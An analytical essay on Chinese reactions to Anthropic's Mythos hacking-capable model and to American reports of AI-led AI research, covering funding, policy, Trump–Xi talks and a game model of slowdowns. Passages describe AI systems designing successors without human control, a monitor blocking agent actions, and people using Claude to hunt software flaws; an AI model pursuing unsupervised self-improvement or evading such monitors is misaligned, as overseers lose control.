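| August | Officials draft sanctions against American AI companies | Retaliation | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
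| 14 September | The CAC issues a new AI governance framework | Caution | Nobody |
| September | China and the United States agree on a channel for AI incidents | Caution | Outside observers |

The Chinese government has taken mostly defensive or cautious steps, while the moves that look like acceleration have come mainly from companies and their founders. As of early December, no Chinese official appears to have cited Mythos as the reason for a new programme or budget.

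China could have a secret programme. A hacking model might need only part of one company's computing power, so the argument that China could hardly hide a project as large as Stargate doesn't rule one out. In ChinaTalk's July 2026 discussion *China's Mythos Moment*, Irene Zhang points out that satellite pictures of data centres don't show which chips are inside or how much they are used. China also built its first nuclear weapons and satellite in great secrecy. But China has few leading AI researchers, many of whom have worked abroad, and it would be hard to miss if they disappeared from public life.

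### DeepSeek's money, Z.ai's forecast and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's fundraising is the best evidence that Mythos caused anyone in China to do more. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had funded the company himself until he raised $7.4 billion from outsiders at a valuation of more than $50 billion, the largest first fundraising by a Chinese start-up. The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* attributes the change to Mythos, citing three people familiar with Liang's thinking.

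The amount equals about 60 per cent of what private investors put into all Chinese AI start-ups in 2025. A plausible reason for its size is that anyone who wanted to match Mythos would expect to spend much more on computing. According to documents leaked to Fortune, Mythos belonged to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's previous best.

The three sources may still have simplified Liang's motives. DeepSeek was paying for a new generation of models and moving to Huawei's chips while richer rivals competed for the same engineers, so it might well have needed outside money soon anyway. Raising the money also doesn't guarantee a matching increase in effort, because DeepSeek couldn't legally buy as many of the best chips as it wanted. And some of the investors might otherwise have put their money into Moonshot or Z.ai, in which case the deal added less to China's total AI funding than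 to DeepSeek's.

If The Information is right, DeepSeek was responding to news alone, since it had no access to Mythos when Liang changed his mind. It is harder to say what would have happened if Anthropic had said nothing. Liang might have reached the same decision a few months later, because the leaked documents had revealed something about the model, and in June anyone could have seen what Fable 5 could do.

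Tang Jie, one of Z.ai's founders, told Elon Musk on X in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. A release at the end of the year would come almost nine months after Anthropic's announcement. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, so Tang's forecast could come true even if Chinese progress didn't speed up. If Founder Park was right about the loss of access, though, keeping to the usual lag would be an achievement. Z.ai also had a reason to sound confident, since it had listed its shares in January.

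Moonshot's Kimi K3 is even weaker evidence of a response. Outsiders said it rivalled the best American models, and ChinaTalk thought it showed that a Chinese Mythos was getting close. K3 came six months after K2.5, which had come six months after K2, so a new model was due anyway. A model of its size must also have been in preparation well before April. Mythos may have affected its final training or release date, but nobody has shown that it did.

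US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to K3 by suggesting sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property, and China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" in reply, according to The Next Web.

### Security companies and a Chinese deterrent

Chinese security companies had a strong commercial reason to take Mythos seriously, because its alarming test results could help them sell protection. In May, NSFOCUS's *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026) opened its case for new defences with those results. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

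In June, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) described Chinese security firms building AI agents to counter AI-driven cyberattacks, while leading state universities trained specialists. What the companies offered did change, but it is unclear how much of the effort was new, because a firm can put an AI label on work it was already doing, as many did with chatbots in 2023.

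Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, did not think such products were enough. Shen's *Mutually assured disruption* (2026) reports a speech in Beijing in which he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that had made finding flaws a hundred times faster. He said American organisations could use it to scan Chinese systems, while Chinese defenders were not even allowed to look at it. He wanted China to have its own version as a deterrent, much as nuclear states deter one another.

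The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on deterrence. A nuclear state can show its rivals that it could retaliate, and they can do little about it. A hacking model is most useful while its owner keeps the flaws it has found secret, because rivals can repair any flaw they learn about. But Zhou's demand doesn't depend on the comparison, because a model that finds flaws helps defenders as much as attackers, and China would want one for its own repairs even if it deterred nobody. That also makes such a model hard to classify, since a government could fund it purely for defence and still end up with a stronger general model. Zhou runs a company that would be an obvious candidate to build or sell one.

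Some Chinese users did have similar tools. Martin reports that days before Chen's article, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search for software flaws automatically. The group had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students could do this with the Claude models they could access, a well-funded Chinese laboratory could probably do much more.

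The government's most direct action against an Anthropic product concerned Claude Code, a tool popular with Chinese programmers, rather than Mythos. In July the government warned of security risks in older versions of the tool. Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use it, Chow wrote in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (2026). The warning may have been sound, but it also gave programmers a reason to switch to Chinese tools.

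### Xi's speech and the future of open models

Three months after the Mythos announcement, on 17 July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country", according to *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). He also objected to countries that "overstretch" the idea of national security. The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement with China to set up an international AI organisation in Shanghai.

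ChinaTalk translates a more cautious passage, in which Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain "under human control". ChinaTalk reads this as a sign that AI safety had risen to the top of the policy agenda, which seems too strong. Xi had asked for better monitoring and emergency systems at the Politburo session of April 2025, a year before Mythos, and China's governance proposals of October 2023 had already said that AI should stay under human control. Mythos may have changed how seriously officials took these existing positions.

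On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators might restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, or bar some future models from public release. This would be a large change for a country whose companies have won users around the world by giving models away. The government's October proposal to limit AI exports also suggests a move toward such restrictions.

Regulators could want such limits for different reasons. They may fear that criminals or hostile groups would turn a freely available Chinese model against China. They may also want to keep a useful weapon to themselves, or stop American companies from learning how Chinese models work. Only the first reason depends much on what Mythos showed about hacking.

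The government was still allowing open releases in July. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 after the Mythos announcement, and Moonshot published Kimi K3, both with no sign of close official scrutiny. ChinaTalk noted that the government didn't seem to test new models for hacking ability.

The same writers estimated what would happen once a Chinese laboratory built a model as strong as Mythos. They considered an ordinary open release, a gradual release starting with ministries and trusted companies, and a secret model that only laboratories and the state could use.

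| Writer | Open release | Gradual release | Secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |

Irene Zhang disagreed with the other three and thought a secret model most likely, at 45 per cent. These are guesses by people who follow Chinese AI closely, and they differ widely. But none of the other three gave an open release more than an even chance, although Chinese laboratories had released nearly all of their best models openly. If they are right, the lasting effect of Mythos in China could be that laboratories there copy Anthropic's policy of restricted access.

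The CAC became slightly more cautious in September. The day after Chen's article, it issued a new version of its AI governance framework, which covers AI agents and robots and treats "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework is guidance without legal force. Mythos probably influenced its emphasis at most, because the CAC's subordinate bodies had been working on loss of control for some time and agreeing on such a document takes more than five months.

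### AI at the Trump–Xi meetings

Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start official talks on AI. In July Reuters reported that the first round would take place before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) notes that this would be the first official dialogue on AI between the two countries under Trump. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators claimed that the US had asked for the talks because it feared it was losing the AI race. Bloomberg's account of anxious officials in Beijing suggests that China had its own reasons to talk.

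The talks took place during trade consultations just before the summit, and Chinese state media called them "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

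The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the American and Chinese leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese government's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The American name is therefore no evidence that Chinese leaders have started planning for superintelligence.

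Mythos probably gave the American and Chinese governments a reason to revive the idea of talks on AI and to concentrate on incidents. Their leaders first agreed to the dialogue five weeks after Anthropic announced the model, but officials from the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, when the best models were far less dangerous. Each government could now imagine suffering an AI-driven attack on its infrastructure and wrongly blaming the other.

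By mid-November, Bessent had said that either side should be able to use the channel to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but the governments hadn't said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same visit, Trump spoke against global AI regulation while Xi urged cooperation on safety, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

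The most concrete result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement goes further if both governments keep to it, but it would not stop either from using a model like Mythos to prepare an attack that a person then approves. The incident channel, as Bessent described it, also would not give Chinese defenders early notice of the flaws Mythos had found, which IDC said they lacked.

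## How China reads American reports of self-improving AI and calls to slow down

Two months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of its programming and research its models were doing. The figures mattered to rivals because, if AI can do AI research, each model helps to build a better one, and the first company to reach that stage might get far ahead of the others. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end point, at which an AI designs and builds its own successor without human help.

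In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. In September, the company said Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

Anthropic counted a task as "led" by AI if the AI did most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervised. This was one grade on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude investigated how staff had carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then graded the tasks, so the model was rating its own contribution. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and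 none was fully autonomous. Many tasks may therefore have had to move up only one grade to produce the jump from 1 to 26 per cent.

### How the figures reached China

Chinese readers had the September figures almost at once. Campbell's article appeared at 6.30 a.m. Beijing time on 18 September. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) followed 49 minutes later and included the scale, the sampling method and the fact that Claude had graded itself. 界面's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026) appeared an hour after that, and its wording makes the 90 per cent figure seem to describe only the work Claude led.

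Both Chinese outlets reported the numbers neutrally. Coverage of the June report had been more ironic. 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026) listed many of Anthropic's results, including that Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the company's new code by May. But its headline means roughly "AI giant about to go public advises you to pause AI research". The outlet seems to have believed the results but doubted Anthropic's motive for suggesting a pause.

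No Chinese company or official appears to have announced a programme, budget or rule in response to the figures. The closest thing to a response came from DeepSeek, which said in late June, three weeks after Anthropic's first report, that it wanted to "at least double the size of every department", according to Hale (2026), in *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*. But DeepSeek had just raised $7.4 billion, which explains a hiring drive better than an American company's coding statistics do.

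### Self-improvement under other names

According to Qian, a search for Chinese reactions might find so little because Chinese laboratories rarely used the term "recursive self-improvement." They were already doing much of what Americans call by that name, but some described the work as something else.

One of Qian's two main examples is the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory. In September 2025 it described software that records how AI agents use tools in real work and feeds those records back into the model's training. The institute also said its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It presented this work as research on "agentic" ability and as a contribution to AI Plus. The other example is MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial. In February 2026 it said AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code.

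Qian thinks that "by most technical readings" both were attempting recursive self-improvement, though neither used the phrase or its Chinese equivalent. Qian is probably right about the direction of the work, but the evidence shows little about how far it had got. A hundred new network designs are valuable only if some are better than existing ones. MiniMax reported its 80 per cent three months before the month covered by Anthropic's identical figure, although its models were clearly weaker, so the share of code that AI writes is evidently a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research.

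Other Chinese companies also describe such a loop, but a slower one in which AI learns from the physical world. Alibaba's Eddie Wu expects AI to build its own training systems and upgrade its own design, but only after it has learned from many real situations, because existing data contain only what people have already expressed. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, describes a "brain" with hands and feet that learns from the results of its actions. Researchers at Tsinghua University write of "self-evolving embodied AI".

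| Date | Who | What they did | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Shanghai Innovation Institute | Fed agents' work back into training | "Self-evolving closed loop" |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Had AI write most of its new code | Near "infinite agent scaling" |
| March 2026 | Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI model | Predicted the main trend of the coming year | "Self-evolution" |
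| September 2026 | 35 researchers, some at ByteDance and Tsinghua | Published a roadmap | "Recursive self-improvement" |

The official language is even more general. The March 2026 five-year plan calls on the country to "explore pathways" to AGI and, in the same sentence, encourages AI agents, embodied AI, "swarm intelligence" and AI that handles images and sound as well as text. The passage does not mention AI that builds its successors.

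Qian traces some of this wording to Chinese scientists. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua spoke of swarms of agents in a 2025 speech on AGI. In 2024 Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed combining general and specialist models, and the plan asks for both. Similar phrases can have a common source, and the State Council's 2017 plan already included swarm intelligence. But the match suggests that the planners were listening more to Chinese scientists than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

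### Whether the aim came from America

This work predates Anthropic's 2026 figures, so they can't have prompted it. The Shanghai institute published nine months before the June report. In March, Luo told policymakers and investors at a state-backed technology forum that there was already a practical path to "self-evolution", according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026).

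Earlier American statements are harder to rule out as an influence. In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei described a cycle in which AI that is good at programming and research produces the next generation of AI, and MiniMax and Luo both spoke after that. But the idea did not originate with Amodei. The British mathematician Jack Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

Qian offers a simpler explanation than imitation or independent discovery. Companies that write software want to write it faster, whatever they believe about AGI, so they will automate as much programming as they can.

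This account probably gives too little weight to American products. Claude Code and similar tools showed that AI agents could do serious programming, and Anthropic accuses MiniMax of having distilled Claude. Chinese laboratories seem to have needed American AI, but not American announcements about self-improvement, to adopt that goal. If an American company had kept its internal statistics secret, its rivals could still have got the idea from the product it sells.

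By September some Chinese researchers were also using the American name. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap by 35 of them, sets out five levels, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). At the first, AI carries out upgrades that people have designed. At the second, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At the third and fourth, it takes over decisions about what to learn next and how to adapt after release. At the fifth, it can redesign the improvement process itself. The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels and put about three-quarters in the first two and 29 (5.9 per cent) in the fifth. They noted that nobody had yet shown steady gains over several generations of models.

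They also saw programming as the clearest route, because tests can quickly check whether a change to software works. That put them closer to Silicon Valley than to the scientists who expect AGI to need a body. The roadmap first appeared on 10 September, a week before Anthropic's 26 per cent figure but three months after its June report, which had gone viral. The June report could have influenced the choice of topic or title, but it can't have influenced most of the 491 papers.

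The roadmap treats recursive self-improvement as a milestone, while the large American laboratories' safety policies also treat it as a danger. OpenAI's policy, for example, is to halt development if AI research becomes fully automated before the company has specified adequate safeguards. Even at the roadmap's fifth level, though, people may still set the goals, protect the tests and veto a release.

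### Liu Shengyu's essay

On 14 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a young engineer at DeepSeek, published an essay called "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday" on his own WeChat blog. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model's calculations run fast on a particular chip. He had just delivered the main kernel for DeepSeek's V4.1.

Liu's essay describes how quickly AI had improved at writing kernels. A year earlier it could look things up for him, read code and find bugs. Now it could study the chip's instructions, measure where each one stalled and improve a kernel by itself. He expected it to match or surpass him in another six months to a year. He did not expect to lose his job, but he thought he would have to stop writing kernels by hand and become what he called a "mecha pilot", steering agents that write them.

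He also saw that he was hastening this himself, because the better his kernels were, the faster DeepSeek could train a model that would replace him. He carried on partly because writing kernels felt like a game and he was proud when his own beat the chipmaker's. His main reason was that stopping would change nothing, since other companies' models would improve anyway and end his career just the same. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, as translated by Irene Zhang in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026).

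This is weak evidence that American progress in AI drives Chinese progress, although it is close to what people mean when they say that competition drives AI development. Liu wrote of "other companies", which include Alibaba and Moonshot as well as OpenAI. He cited no figure on automated research, and Anthropic's 26 per cent came out three days later. Using AI at work had convinced him. A follow-up note clarified that the essay was his personal view, not his company's position.

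The most informative part of the essay is a footnote about Liu's own workplace, a subject on which an engineer can report reliably. Liu explained that colleagues "and their AI agents" had written another important part of V4.1, the component that picks out which earlier text matters most. So by September 2026 agents were helping to write core software for DeepSeek's models, a fact Liu mentioned only in passing while crediting his co-workers. Qian says outsiders miss this kind of case when they look for particular terms.

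The essay's wide readership also makes it some evidence of Chinese opinion. It had more than 100,000 readers on WeChat and topped the most-discussed list on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Much of the attention went to a passage near the end, where Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide AI openly and cheaply to everyone. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang found overwhelming support in the comments, some of which called Anthropic "techno-fascist".

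The day after publication, Liu wrote that readers had missed his point, which was to say goodbye to a way of working he loved, not to set DeepSeek against Anthropic. Some commentators still turned the essay into an argument about policy. 字母榜's *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧* presents Liu as a critic of the American "consensus" for slowing down, and adds that slowing down protects the front-runner and is suicide for the one behind. That argument is the commentator's, as Liu's essay does not discuss any proposal to slow down, but Liu's distrust of Anthropic makes it easy to see why somebody would attribute it to him.

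### American warnings and the charge of containment

Alongside its disclosures, Anthropic asked AI laboratories in June, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In an essay on 12 September, Amodei went further and called for slowing AI development worldwide. He acknowledged that this would require cooperation with China, but he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and asked the United States to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

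The Chinese government responded to the Anthropic CEO's essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes an editorial in Global Times, a state newspaper, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. A friendly reply was even less likely because, a few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation, and China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

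Global Times then asked several experts about the American debate, in an article that Sputnik reprinted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, said no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not yet given them a decisive lead. Zhou Mi, at a research academy for trade, thought Americans feared that others would do to them what Americans would do to others.

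None of the three experts is an AI researcher, and a state newspaper chose them. Their comments show which interpretation the authorities were happy to publish, not what Chinese laboratories thought. The experts also treated opposite American positions as containment. Politicians such as House Speaker Mike Johnson had rejected a moratorium because it would help China, while Amodei wanted a slowdown partly on terms that would hold China back. If both supporting and opposing a slowdown are taken as proof of the same motive, the American debate can't count as evidence against that motive.

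Still, Anthropic's own publications give the charge a solid basis. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which came out three weeks before the June report, urged Washington to tighten chip controls and stop distillation to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It said that safety talks with China would go best if that lead was large. A Chinese official who read that in May and then a proposal for a joint slowdown in June could reasonably conclude that the company wanted to keep China in second place.

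The warnings could be sincere even if that conclusion is right. *2028* argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper safety work, so someone who really fears AI could want a large lead to prevent that. Zhang believes that many Chinese observers underestimate how sincere such people are. When she explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years, he found it too simple to be the whole story. She writes that analysts in Beijing look for the motive in balance sheets and opinion polls. Anthropic's preparations to sell shares gave them an obvious financial motive to point to.

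Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like in practice if the United States wants China to work with it on the safety of advanced AI while denying China the chips to build such systems.

### Who took the warnings at face value

American warnings contain three separate claims: that AI is speeding up AI research, that this is dangerous, and that the people giving the warning would slow down if others did. Many Chinese readers seem to accept the first. The technology press printed the figures without disputing them, and Liu's forecast about his own work was as striking as anything in Anthropic's report.

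Chinese officials accept much of the second claim, at least in public, as Xi's July speech and the CAC's September framework showed. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also called for faster work on setting up a system to prevent and manage AI risks. But Chinese leaders held most of these positions before the American disclosures. Anthropic says that more and more researchers and policy experts in China worry about AI safety, but that few laboratories act on this concern. In 2025 only three of the 13 leading laboratories had published any safety test results.

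The third claim has found almost no support in China. No Chinese official or laboratory head appears to have endorsed the September call for a slowdown, even with conditions. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month frightened many Americans, but Zhang reports that it met with scepticism in China. Liu comes closest to sharing the alarm. He wrote that human beings have never hesitated to destroy themselves, but he concluded, contrary to Amodei, that he might as well keep going.

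### Two inferences from the same disclosures

People disagree about whether American laboratories should publish such figures. Some argue that disclosure spurs rivals, who learn that automated research works and hurry to match it. Others argue that it makes shared caution possible, because nobody will agree to slow down over a danger they can't see. Each argument depends on several premises, and the Chinese evidence is more relevant to some of these premises than to others.

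| Premise | Needed for | Chinese evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratories learn of the figures and believe them | Both | Supported by the press coverage, though few laboratory leaders have commented |
| The figures give them a new aim | Spur | Weakened, since several had the aim already |
| They have resources to spare for it | Spur | Mixed: DeepSeek has new money but too few chips |
| They would do less if the figures were secret | Spur | Untested |
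| They think the danger threatens them too | Caution | Partly supported by official statements |
| They expect Americans to slow down if they do | Caution | Weakened by almost every reply |
| Each side could check the other | Caution | Untested |

The decision is a game, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses when to start recursive self-improvement while another party faces the same choice. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a Chinese laboratory takes the danger seriously and values the outcomes at 6 if both sides hold off, 5 if it starts alone, 1 if both start, and 0 if only the Americans start. If *q* is the chance that the Americans start, then starting has an expected value of 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, and holding off has an expected value of 6(1 − *q*). The laboratory should therefore start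 whenever *q* is above one half.

A frightening and credible warning might lower the value of starting alone from 5 to 3. The laboratory would then hold off unless *q* was above three-quarters, so the warning alone would make caution easier. But a company that warns of the danger while reporting that its own AI now leads a quarter of its research also gives rivals a reason to raise *q*. Liu and Ma both seem to put *q* close to 1, and at that level the laboratory starts even if it fully believes the warning. American politicians have also pushed the estimate up. The day after Amodei's essay, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

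Limited evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories didn't need these figures to begin automating their research. The figures could still have spurred them on if they used them to persuade investors, settle an internal argument or move engineers between projects, and this might not become public. Anthropic also published its most striking number less than three months ago, too recently for much of a response to show.

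Disclosure could do more to encourage shared caution if it covered restraint as well as progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does this in part, reporting how the company monitors its agents as well as the 26 per cent figure. IT之家 relayed some of the monitoring details, including that a live monitor had blocked about one action in 47,000 in August. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company and check such figures. These evaluators could make an American slowdown more believable in Beijing, but only if Chinese laboratories trusted them and were willing to let evaluators into their own organisations.
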